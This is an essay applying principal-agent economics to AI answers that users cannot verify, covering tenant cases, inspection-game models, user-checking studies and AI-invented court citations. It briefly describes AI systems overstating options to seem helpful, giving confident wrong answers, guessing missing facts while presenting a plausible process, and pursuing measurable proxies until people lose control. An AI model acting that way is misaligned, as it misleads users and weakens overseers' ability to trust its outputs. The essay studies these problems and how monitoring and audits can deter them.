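# Principal-agent problems when users cannot verify AI outputs: monitoring, discipline and bulk testing

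## Principals, agents and AI output that the user cannot judge

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to carry out a task and cannot fully see what the agent knows or does. Economists developed the theory to describe employers and workers, owners and managers, and patients and doctors. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because people give AI systems questions and tasks whose results they have no good way to judge. The user is the principal. The agent could be either the model that produced the answer or the provider, meaning the firm that trains the model or sells or resells access to it.

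In early November 2026 Klaus Elmfelt, a 60-year-old tenant from Denmark, sued OpenAI, which provides the chatbot ChatGPT, in San Francisco. Two news reports, Proto Thema's *ChatGPT* in Greece and Heute's *Klaus vertraute auf ChatGPT* in Austria, summarise his complaint. He had fallen out with the company that managed his home over his two dogs, and he believed that his landlord owed him money. According to the complaint, ChatGPT's replies assured him that Danish law let him stop paying rent and that he could not be evicted, and the chatbot drafted his letter announcing that he would stop. He lost his home in June 2026, after three months of unpaid rent. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

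The journalist Josh Marcus, in *The new public defender*, describes a case that ended better for the user. Lynn White, who was behind on the payments for her mobile home in California, had lost in court with an appointed attorney. She appealed without a lawyer, using ChatGPT and the AI tool Perplexity to research the law and draft her responses. She overturned the eviction notice and avoided more than $70,000 in penalties and overdue rent. A tenant without legal training would probably have found both sets of replies convincing. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) attributes the difficulty to this gap between looking competent and being accurate, which leaves the user with the burden of verification, the work of finding out whether the output is correct.

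### Hidden action, moral hazard and agency rent

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the basic theory with a gold mine. An employer cannot see whether her worker digs hard or idles, so his effort is a hidden action. She sees only the find, which is worth either $2,000 or $500. The chance of the $2,000 find is two in three if he works hard and one in three if he idles. On a fixed wage the worker idles, because digging hard takes effort and earns him nothing extra, and the employer can expect $1,000. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that the agent has reason to depart from what the principal wants because the principal cannot observe what the agent does.

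A bonus for the rich find can give the worker a reason to dig. Hard work raises the chance of that find from one third to two thirds, so he digs whenever a third of the bonus exceeds what the effort costs him. With a $100 bonus, the employer can expect about $1,433 and the worker $67. His effort costs him at most $33, or he would still idle. The difference, at least $33, is an agency rent, meaning pay beyond what the same work would have cost an employer who could watch it. The worker keeps this rent because the employer cannot fine him for a poor find.

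Moral hazard concerns what an agent does after he is hired. Adverse selection concerns what he already knows beforehand, as when a used-car dealer knows which of his cars are defective and the buyer does not. Either problem may leave the principal worse off than if she could observe what the agent knows and does. Rauba and colleagues call this shortfall agency loss.

The bonus works only because the employer can tell a rich find of gold from a poor one. A tenant with a page of legal advice often cannot tell whether the advice is good, and so has no basis for a bonus.

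### The same answer for a lawyer and for a tenant

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can learn their quality. A buyer can judge a search good before paying, for example by checking the size of a table. The quality of an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, becomes clear in use. The buyer of a credence good may never learn its quality. For example, a driver whose mechanic has replaced the gearbox knows that the car runs, but not whether the old gearbox needed replacing. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods in 1973.

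The class a good belongs to depends partly on the buyer. Hindustan Times' *People Are Using AI for Divorce Advice* describes a Toronto family lawyer, Steven Benmor, whose client answered a draft prenuptial agreement with a 13-part list of revisions. Benmor recognised a chatbot's work and knew that it was mistaken, but he worried about what he would have to charge the client to explain why. Logan Burns, a pastor in Georgia who was handling his own custody case, lacked that expertise. He had learned from ChatGPT of a rule that a state's courts usually gain jurisdiction over custody once the child has lived there for six months. His children had not yet lived in Montana that long, so he wrote to the judge that the Montana court had no jurisdiction. The rule is real, but Burns learned from the judge that it has an exception for emergencies, and he had himself filed an emergency request.

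For a lawyer, such an answer is at worst an experience good, because she discovers the flaw when she uses the answer and looks up the provision. For a tenant it is usually a credence good, even after the dispute is over. A tenant who accepts a payment plan on a chatbot's advice and keeps her home may never discover that the eviction notice was void, and one who loses cannot tell whether the cause was bad advice, weak facts or a strict judge. Elmfelt did find out, if his complaint is accurate, but an eviction is an unusually obvious sign that something went wrong. A layperson would not notice an unclaimed defence or a poor settlement, so the errors that reach newspapers and court records are a skewed sample. Hindustan Times reported that Damien Charlotin, who tracks AI errors in litigation, had found 148 rulings in family cases where the judge pointed out invented citations or other signs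 of AI error, but that count includes only mistakes that somebody competent happened to check.

The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that a check exposes an existing error. A low-information user is one with a low *d* on the task at hand, whatever their schooling. In a tenancy dispute, a surgeon is a low-information user, but a housing clerk who left school at sixteen may not be. The legal-aid site OregonLawHelp tells readers to check any law that an AI tool mentions. This is sound advice, but it raises *d* less than one would hope. Burns's rule would have passed the check, because the rule was real and he did not know that an exception applied to him. A University of Sussex commentary on housing similarly argues that AI gives renters legal information, while landlords keep access to legal strategy.

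### The provider and the model

The tenant depends on the provider, and the provider depends on the model. These are separate agency relations. Most of the standard theory applies readily to the tenant's relation with the provider. The provider is a firm with revenue, costs and a reputation, and it takes hidden actions, since it decides which model answers, how much computation the answer gets and what the training rewards.

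In relation to the model, the provider is the principal. It shapes the model's behaviour through training but does not fully know what that behaviour will be. Rauba and colleagues write mainly about systems in which one model supervises others, but their reasons apply to providers too. Engineers can read every one of a model's parameters, but they struggle to work out what computation those parameters carry out. A model's explanation of its answer usually comes after the fact and need not match the process that produced the answer. A provider therefore learns about its model largely by examining its output, much as an employer learns about a worker.

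Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, model the conflict of interest between a user and an AI. A user reads a conversation *τ* and then takes an action *a* in a world whose true state is *ω*. Her payoff is *u*(*a*, *ω*) − *c*(*τ*), the value of that action in that world minus the cost of the conversation. (The paper allows for several users whose actions affect one another, but one is enough here.) The AI's payoff is *v*(*τ*, *ω*), which does not include *a*. Training has left the AI behaving as though it maximised *v*, which does not require it to have desires, and *v* measures how good the advice is or seems, not how things turn out for the person who follows it. If *v* rewards perceived helpfulness, the AI may overstate whatever is surprising about an option, and the paper gives a numerical example in which a rational user gains nothing from an AI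 that makes only accurate statements. It suggests that users could instead be asked to judge the advice after they have acted. That would help with experience goods, but less with credence goods, which users can judge little better afterwards than they could at first.

An older account of the same relation starts from contracts. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real contracts are always incomplete because the parties cannot think of everything, drafting takes effort, and courts cannot enforce terms about matters they cannot verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour in training, is incomplete for similar reasons. In their example, a robot is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room, so it does not avoid a vase that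 appears in its path. A human mover with the same contract would walk around the vase, because she reads an unwritten term into the contract and expects to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed if she breaks it.

Elmfelt's alleged request for a letter had an unwritten term of this kind, which was to warn the user if the letter could lead to the loss of their home. A solicitor would have inferred that term, and professional rules and the threat of a negligence claim would have given her reason to honour it. Immorlica and colleagues credit generative models with at least a semblance of common sense, so guessing the unwritten term is probably less of an obstacle than it was in 2019. Enforcing it is harder, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubted that fines, dismissal or loss of custom would work on machines. They also draw on a result about agents with several duties, which is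 that strong rewards for the duty a principal can measure pull effort away from the duties she cannot. For example, a letter's tone is easy to score, but checking its account of Danish tenancy law takes a Danish lawyer.

### An agent that earns no wage

Nobody can penalise a model by cutting its pay, because it earns nothing. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) states that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it. A model with fixed parameters does not meet this condition. It will not take more care next week because a customer cancelled today, though its provider might. Training serves some of the same purpose as pay, but it changes the agent, whereas a wage gives an unchanged agent a reason to behave differently.

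Thousands of copies of one model may be at work at once. A careless solicitor harms her own clients, but a flaw in a model affects everyone who asks the relevant question, and so does a fix. Copies also make it hard to say who the agent is, and it is currently unclear whether the law would treat the model, the running copy or the conversation as the unit. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law could create incentives for AI agents themselves only after sorting them into discrete agents with stable, coherent goals.

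A provider can also retrain a model, or cheaply run it on the same case a thousand times to see how often it cuts corners. This is the largest advantage that the principal of an AI has over the principal of a person, because an employer cannot return a worker to exactly the same situation even once.

Discipline means whatever makes good work pay better than poor work for an agent, or removes agents and behaviours that do poor work. It can reach a model by four routes:

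- Users check answers and reject the bad ones, which deters poor work only if the checks catch enough of it and something follows.
- Providers lose customers, reputation or lawsuits over bad output, and so have a commercial reason to improve it.
- Training adjusts the model towards outputs that human judges, or programs standing in for them, score highly.
- Tests run the model on very many cases and score the results, so that the provider can repair or withhold a model that does badly.

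When users cannot check answers well, commercial discipline can weaken, because customers do not leave over errors they never notice. Training can also become less effective if the judges who score answers know no more than the users. A judge who knows no tenancy law, for example, may score a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one. Tests depend least on users' ability to check answers, since whoever builds the test can hire a lawyer to write the answer key.

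### Whether the economic theory carries over

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued for relying on existing agency theory. He was answering Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured stand-ins for human goals, such as profits or fewer complaints, until people lose control of where society is heading. Hanson took this to mean that agency rents and failures would outgrow the benefits of abler agents, and he could find no support for that in the very large literature on agency. Economists have identified many things that make agency harder, including actions hidden from both principals and rival agents, noisy outcomes, and agents who are unique or who coordinate easily, but they have not found that smarter agents make it harder, other things equal. Agency rents are modest even in their models,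 which typically assume perfectly rational agents. Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom, and he doubts that the child does worse as the candidates become more capable. He thinks anyone who claims that AI is radically different needs to argue for it.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson took up the challenge and consulted several contract theorists. Their most telling finding was that the standard models assume the principal is perfectly rational, like the agent. After a long search, they had found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also found the models brittle, because results depend on details such as how effort translates into outcomes. A modest rent in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another. Most models also assume the principal knows everything the agent might do, which rules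 out the accidents that worry many AI researchers. None of this implies that rents will be large. Carlier and Davidson thought that AI agents might earn some, but that easy copying could increase competition and hold them down. They also thought that new models built for the purpose could be more informative.

Hanson replied that critics can accuse any theory of relying on sensitive assumptions, and that ordinary agency relations are already full of things that principals fail to foresee. He has a point about brittleness, since an objection that applies to every model does not show that AI is special. The lack of models of an outmatched principal is a stronger objection, because the dispute is about that kind of principal. Newer work has begun to apply contract theory to AI. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* lists several models, including one of users who can quit a service at any time and one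 that treats alignment as deterrence by a costly auditor.

Economics has more to offer on the tenant's narrower problem than this exchange suggests, because research on credence goods begins with an expert who knows more than the client. The two sides also agree more than their tone implies. Hanson lists hidden actions and noisy outcomes among the things that make agency hard, and Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise as monitoring gets harder and to fall with competition. But competition disciplines agents only if somebody can tell which ones are better. Hanson's young monarch presumably has other adults at court who can read the accounts, whereas a tenant who asks a second copy of the same model may get the same mistake again.

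## How checking disciplines an agent, and when users stop checking

Checking disciplines an agent when poor work costs him more, on average, than it saves him. Take a solicitor who could skip looking up the current law on evictions. Skipping it saves him *g*. If his client finds out, he loses *L*, because she refuses to pay, complains or goes elsewhere. She checks a share *p* of his work with a detection rate of *d*. She therefore catches a skipped step with probability *p·d*, and careful work pays him at least as well as careless work when

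*p·d·L* ≥ *g*.

*Reputation and Delegated Public Spending* (2025) treats inspections that may be inconclusive in the same way, multiplying the inspection rate by the chance that an inspection is conclusive.

If *g* is 1 and *L* is 20, a client with a detection rate of 0.8 has to check one job in sixteen. At a detection rate of 0.2, she has to check one in four. At 0.04, even checking every job is not enough, because the solicitor expects to lose only 0.8, which is less than the 1 he saves. With these values, a low-information user can make up for weak checks by checking more often only if her detection rate is above 0.05. Below that, she needs a better check or a heavier penalty.

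The condition assumes that the client never rejects good work. If she also rejects a share *f* of good jobs, the careful solicitor risks the penalty too, and the condition becomes *p*·(*d* − *f*)·*L* ≥ *g*. At *d* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, the client would have to check half of the work instead of a quarter. A tenant who distrusts hesitant right answers as often as confident wrong ones gives the agent no reason to be careful, however often she checks.

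### When the user decides whether to check

Checking takes time, and a user who expects to find nothing won't check. Economists study this choice with the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the game for police and citizens and assumes that every inspection uncovers the offence. Imperfect checks are easy to add by letting *d* be the probability that a check catches a bad output. Suppose the time a check takes is worth *c* to the user, and catching a bad output is worth *B* to her. If the agent cuts corners in a share *q* of jobs, the average benefit of a check is *q·d·B*.

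If that is more than *c*, she checks everything and the agent stops cutting corners. She then finds nothing and stops checking, and the agent goes back to his old ways. The only resting point is a mixture in which neither side gains by changing. The agent cuts corners with probability *c*/(*d·B*), which leaves the user indifferent about checking, and she checks with probability *g*/(*d·L*), which leaves him indifferent about cutting corners. With *c* = 2 and *B* = 100, and with *g* and *L* as before, the results are:

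| Detection rate | User checks | Agent cuts corners | Poor work the user fails to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.25% of jobs | 2.5% of jobs | 2.4% of jobs |
| 0.2 | 25% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 96% |

A user with a detection rate of 0.2 checks four times as often as a user with a rate of 0.8, yet still receives four times as much poor work. At 0.04, the agent always cuts corners and the user always checks, because catching one bad job in 25 just about justifies the effort. If her detection rate fell below 0.02, she would stop checking.

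The penalty *L* does not appear in the formula for how often the agent cuts corners, so a heavier penalty only lets the user check less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". It notes that in laboratory experiments, inspectors do check less when punishments rise, but offenders respond to the punishment more than the theory predicts. Ishikawa and Fontanari reach a similar conclusion by simulating finite populations in which people copy whoever is doing better. High penalties can eliminate offending in these populations, but so can very light ones, and medium penalties do worst. When inspectors are extremely rare, the size of the penalty stops mattering. The paradox therefore seems to depend on players who calculate perfectly, and it is a poor reason to give up on penalties. More usefully, the formula also implies that easier or more accurate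 checks reduce corner-cutting directly.

A user who could commit to a fixed rate of checking would lose much less. At a detection rate of 0.8, checking slightly more than 6.25% of jobs, whatever she expected to find, would keep the agent honest at a cost of about 0.13 per job, compared with a loss of 2.5 per job in the inspection game. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that commits to inspecting a random 10% of the code modules that have passed a first evaluation. The same paper shows that such a principal could always save money by inspecting slightly less and paying proportionally more for the work she does inspect, so its model has no best policy, though real budgets would limit how far she could go. The harder problem is keeping to the schedule when the checks almost never find anything. A company with an audit department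 might manage it, but a tenant with only one letter to send has no series of jobs to schedule checks for.

### Checking only what is easy to see

These calculations use a single detection rate for the whole job, but users notice some faults far more easily than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent who divides his attention among several tasks. His costs depend only on the total attention he gives, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the rest. For example, opponents of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Factory workers on piece rates similarly have reason to produce more goods of lower quality, or to neglect the machines. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the harder it is to measure the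 other tasks, the less a principal should reward the one she can measure, and that sometimes the best contract is a flat wage with no incentives.

Under the deterrence condition, a solicitor may take care over citations but neglect defences. Suppose his client checks a quarter of his work, and a check detects an invented citation with probability 0.8 but an overlooked defence with probability 0.04. Carelessness with citations saves him 1 and costs him 4 on average. Failing to look for defences also saves him 1, but costs him only 0.2. He will get the citations right and neglect the defences, even if she checks every job. If his time is limited, more checking may make his advice worse, because the extra care over citations could take time away from defences.

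A model does not adjust its attention to suit one client, but training can have a similar effect because the human judges who score its answers also miss errors. Some visible features of AI-written legal text have become more common. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints filed by people without lawyers in American federal civil cases. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those the researchers flagged as AI-written had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 3.98 for complaints from before ChatGPT's release. On standard forms, which leave less room for free drafting, the flagged complaints had slightly fewer citations than the older ones. The study counted citations but did not test whether they supported the argument, so it cannot show that the substance of the complaints got worse.

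Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and tasks that are hard to measure to another, with weak incentives. A law office could similarly let an AI tool compile authorities, which a clerk can look up, and leave the choice of defence to a salaried solicitor.

### A model that does not respond to the individual user

The inspection game assumes that the agent reacts to checking. A model with fixed parameters does not, and its provider reacts to customers as a group but hardly to any one of them. An individual user therefore cannot influence the error rate, and she benefits from checking only through the errors she catches. She gains by checking as long as error rate × *d* × *B* is more than *c*. With the same values of *c* and *B* as before, a user with a detection rate of 0.8 stops checking when the error rate falls below 2.5%,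 and a user with a detection rate of 0.2 stops when it falls below 10%.

The percentages match those in the inspection game. There, a human agent who cut corners more often than that would provoke more checks, which would lead him to cut corners less often. A fixed model doesn't respond to checks, so the percentage is only the point at which the user stops checking.

Suppose the model's error rate falls from 12% to 5% and then to 2%. At 12% both users check. The first misses errors in 2.4% of outputs and the second in 9.6%. At 5% only the first user checks. She misses errors in 1% of outputs, while the second user accepts errors in all 5%. At 2% neither checks, so both accept errors in 2% of outputs. The first user therefore accepts twice as many errors from the best model as from the middle one. She is still better off, because her total cost per job, including checks and missed errors,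 falls from 3 to 2. Anyone who was relying on her checks, such as a client or a court, is worse off.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models a user who chooses whether to check and for how long. In its worked example, finding an error, if there is one, takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses the user ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if the model is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that threshold, a user who knows the error rate checks worse models for longer and lets errors through at the same 0.85% rate whichever model she uses. Better models therefore save her time but don't reduce the errors in her finished work until one is good enough that she stops checking. The exact result depends on every minute of checking being equally likely to turn up the error. If the user stops as soon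 as she finds an error, she lets slightly more through with better models, at a rate of 0.84% with a model that is wrong 2% of the time and 0.60% with one that is wrong 30% of the time.

Few users know the error rate. In the same example, a user who believes that the model is ten times as reliable as it is saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. A user who underestimates its reliability by the same factor loses only seven minutes. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, somebody would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. A tenant will never do this, but a firm or a testing laboratory could.

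### When the person who checks is not the one who pays

People often use AI on someone else's behalf. An employee or a lawyer who does this is the AI's principal but also the agent of an employer or client, and may bear only part of the harm from an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how carefully to check the result, while her employer sees only the outcome.

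Under the default values, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while her employer gains 14 and loses 12. If the effort of doing the task lowers her payoff by 2 and she cannot spot the AI's errors, she can expect 2.5 from doing the work herself and 3.1 from passing on the AI's output unchecked. She therefore passes it on, and the employer's payoff falls from 6.9 to 4.9. She does this because failure hurts her less than it hurts her employer, not because she has false beliefs about the AI or is unusually lazy.

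In the model, the worker delegates everything or nothing because she gains or loses the same amount on each task she delegates. A very small difference in the ability to detect errors can therefore lead one worker to delegate everything and another to delegate nothing. Huang and colleagues find that AI raises the value of workers who are good at checking and can lower the value of those who are not, even when the AI improves average success. Seeing one employee use AI well gives an employer little evidence about whether another will.

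*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* extends the argument to whole populations. It describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each user saves effort by skipping verification, but if most do so, the standard of shared knowledge falls for all of them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, some people keep checking indefinitely if checking takes sufficiently less effort than finding the answer themselves. For example, if the effort of finding the answer equals 40% of a correct answer's value, the effort of checking must be below 24% of that value. I would put more weight on that condition than on either paper's general outlook, because the effort needed to check varies enormously from one task to the next.

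### What people can afford to verify

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on that variation. Each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost to verify. The paper calculates the cost to verify as the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work is good, divided by the expert's experience. A compiler reports a coding error within milliseconds, while a venture capital investment may take years to prove good or bad. Experience speeds up the check but also raises the wage, so an expert with four times the experience and five times the pay costs 25% more for the same check.

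A task belongs to the "verifiable share" if an AI can do it for less than a human's wage and a person can check it for less than the check is worth. If a task meets only the first condition, firms still have reason to use AI for it, because they keep the savings and other people bear part of the damage. The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks AI can do affordably minus the share people can verify affordably.

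This subtraction can mislead. Suppose AI could do 60% of tasks and people could verify 60%, but only 40% of tasks were in both groups. The gap would be zero, yet AI could still do a fifth of all tasks without people being able to verify the results. The verifiable share is a better guide for a user assessing her own situation.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen because computing power keeps growing while human time does not, and because automating junior work removes the practice through which people learn to check. This outcome is likely in their theory largely because they assume that verification depends on human time and experience. They recommend investing in tools that could make checking easier, but warn against using AI to verify AI, because the two may share blind spots. Murray notes in *Seeing real value from AI*, a summary of their work for MIT Sloan, that people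 have so far adopted AI mostly where they can check its output quickly, as with summaries, images and code.

### How well people check when they try

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of how users check a system that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays a record of its steps. In the first, employees of a large technology firm supervised several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the system had guessed the youth price because it could not find it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them arrived at the right figure. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the system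 was not using the official website.

In the second study, participants saw finished answers and were asked whether they were correct. When the answer was wrong, they correctly judged it wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the system's steps, 52% with a cited summary and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. When the answer was right, they judged it correctly 83% to 100% of the time. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. In the third study, a new interface helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident than before that the answer was right.

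These scores are roughly detection rates, and they probably overstate how well ordinary users would do, because the participants worked in technology and knew to look for mistakes. The differences between the displays are uncertain because there were so few participants and each display had different questions. With the cited summary, participants took an average of six and a half minutes per judgement, including time spent thinking aloud. If a wrong answer wastes an hour, a check that takes this long and catches 52% of errors is worth making only if the system is wrong more than about one time in five. Many people who skip such checks are therefore behaving sensibly.

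Expert checking is also slow. OpenAI said that frontier models could complete the professional tasks in its GDPval benchmark about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the benchmark's own paper reports a speed gain of between 1.12 and 1.39 times for GPT-5 once an expert has reviewed the output and redone whatever failed. Lijo also discusses an experiment in which management consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities. They finished faster than colleagues without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much or judged that an experiment did not justify much checking, and the published data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

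Lijo then tested the effect of trust on AI reviewers checking nine figures in each AI-drafted brief against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. No wrong figures got through when the instructions gave the true rate. This suggests that automated reviewers can also stop checking too early, but it is not evidence about people.

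Murray reports that AI models now produce more code than anyone can realistically audit line by line, and that it often ships anyway, but gives no figure for how often. Lijo cites one trial in which programmers finished 56% faster with AI and another in which experienced developers took 19% longer, but neither result measures how much of the code anyone read. Programmers have an advantage over tenants because they can find some errors with little effort by using a compiler or automated tests. But a test suite covers only what somebody thought to test, so programmers also face the multitask problem.

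### Court filings with invented citations

Court filings provide evidence from outside the laboratory because judges and opposing lawyers look up the citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions from around the world in which a party relied on material that an AI invented or garbled. When Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the entries on 12 October 2026, the list held 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 were American. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the American cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The cases involving lawyers numbered four in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the date of the count. The split was similar at the start of June, when UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found about 60% and 40% among 1,058 American cases. Coding errors appear to be few, since Stanford's Center for Internet and Society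 (Stanford CIS, 2025) had to discard three of the 117 lawyers' cases it drew from the list.

The number of cases in each group depends on how many AI-assisted filings the group makes, how often its members fail to check them, and how often a court notices and writes about it, so the split alone does not show that lawyers check more. If self-represented litigants made one and a half times as many AI-assisted filings as lawyers, the same rate of unchecked errors in both groups would produce the split we see, assuming that courts noticed equally often. Self-represented litigants do seem to use AI heavily. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a Stanford finding that more than a third of this year's civil suits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. The growth in cases is ambiguous in the same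 way, since more AI use would produce more cases even if everyone checked as carefully as before.

The two groups probably fail for different reasons. According to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), people without lawyers have no access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that an AI can invent a case. Their detection rate is low, and they see little reason to check. A lawyer can find out in minutes whether a case exists, and has a professional duty to do so. Her detection rate for this kind of error is close to 1, so an invented case in her brief nearly always means that nobody checked. The 587 cases are therefore strong evidence that people who can check do not always do so, but they do not show how often lawyers fail to check.

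Courts have responded by raising the penalty. Vaquill found a median penalty of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000 among the 158 lawyers' cases with a recorded sum, and a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that cases keep growing despite fines and referrals to the bar. It also cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models, in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently fall and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Newer models have since replaced both, but the comparison still shows that a model that has become visibly better at most things may be no better at citations, so a lawyer who relaxes because of the general improvement stops checking too soon.

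The other remedy is to make checking easier. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a non-profit, that let anyone compare AI's legal work with real court records. They should help most with cases that do not exist. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 20% were false quotations and 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed. The true share of misdescribed cases is probably higher, since a court is less likely to notice them. A tenant can detect an invented case by searching for it and a false quotation by comparing it with the judgment, but she has to read and understand the judgment to discover that a real case does not support her argument.

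## How experts behave when clients cannot judge them

Counts of court filings cannot show how people respond to more checking, because judges do not choose at random which filings to check. In a field experiment, the researcher decides who faces more checks and measures how they respond.

### Government audits of village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared audits by a government agency with oversight by villagers. It studied 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel in 2003 and 2004. A national programme, financed by a World Bank loan, gave a typical village about $8,800, more than the village government usually spent in a year. An elected team bought the materials, hired the workers and explained its spending at open village meetings.

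Olken needed a measure of theft that did not depend on the team's accounts. After construction, engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much material it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He used this information to estimate the true cost of each road and compared it with the cost the team had reported. Some sand always blows off the lorries, so he also had four short test roads built to learn how much material disappears without any theft. After allowing for these losses, he found that about 24% of reported spending was missing on average.

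A project normally had about a 4% chance of an audit. In 283 of the villages, people learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that auditors would present the findings at a public meeting. Missing spending on the roads was 19.2% in these villages and 27.7% in the others. This difference of 8.5 percentage points is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but when culverts, retaining walls and similar works are included, the drop is 9.1 points and significant. One alternative calculation, which in effect leaves out 13 of the 50 groups of villages, gives only 4.8 points for the roads. Olken puts the effect at about eight points, or roughly 30% of the missing money. Villages that auditors also visited during construction did no better than those visited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any correction the auditors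 ordered.

Audits thus became 25 times as likely, but almost a fifth of the money still went missing. The deterrence condition *p·d·L* ≥ *g* suggests that this happened because the detection rate *d* had not risen to 1 along with the audit rate *p*. Auditors reported a fault in 90% of the villages, but most of the faults were in the paperwork. Half the villages had not kept the daily ledger properly, 38% had not followed the tendering rules, and 17% lacked receipts. Bad paperwork was a warning sign, since villages whose paperwork scored one standard deviation better had 5.5 points less money missing, but it rarely proved theft.

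The penalty *L* was also small. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, so a dishonest official mainly risked having to return the money in public or losing the next election. Audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending went missing in those audited villages. He did not assign election dates at random, so other differences between the villages may explain part of this effect. Still, the pattern fits the theory better than the idea that audits reach a natural limit.

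Theft also took the form that was hardest to see. Even without audits, the reported price of a load of sand was close to the market price, because anyone can ask a supplier what sand costs. Nearly the whole gap came from quantities, which an inspector can check only by digging. Audits reduced that gap, but they coincided with a change in who got the jobs, which the auditors did not examine. About 30% of surveyed households had somebody working for pay on the road. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have such work in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely.

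Hiring relatives may have replaced stealing, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent shifts his effort to whatever the principal does not measure. The hiring may also have been an honest attempt to find reliable workers before the audit. Olken leans towards the first explanation because audits did not increase the hiring of other well-connected villagers, who should have been reliable for similar reasons. But he calls the evidence only suggestive.

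### What the villagers watched

Villagers seem to be natural monitors, since they have to use the road. In some villages, the researchers sent 300 or 500 invitations to each meeting where the team accounted for its spending. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without an invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. In other villages, the researchers also attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations and had a summary of the answers read out at the meeting.

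Attendance rose by about 40% in the villages that received only invitations, and nearly all the additional attendees were villagers with no official position. Discussion of possible corruption became about 50% more common. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 points under either arrangement, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

Invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but did not reduce missing materials. Materials made up more than two thirds of the cost of a road, so total losses hardly changed. A worker who exposed wage theft could expect to get his own money back, whereas a villager who exposed missing rock would share the benefit with about 2,500 other adults. Invitations also reduced wage theft less where more of the workers came from outside the village and so could not attend the meetings. Olken's survey suggests that wage theft was not easier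 for villagers to detect, since their suspicions of corruption were somewhat related to inflated prices for materials and almost unrelated to missing wages.

The comment forms reduced theft only where schools distributed all of them. Officials who helped hand out the forms could give them to their supporters.

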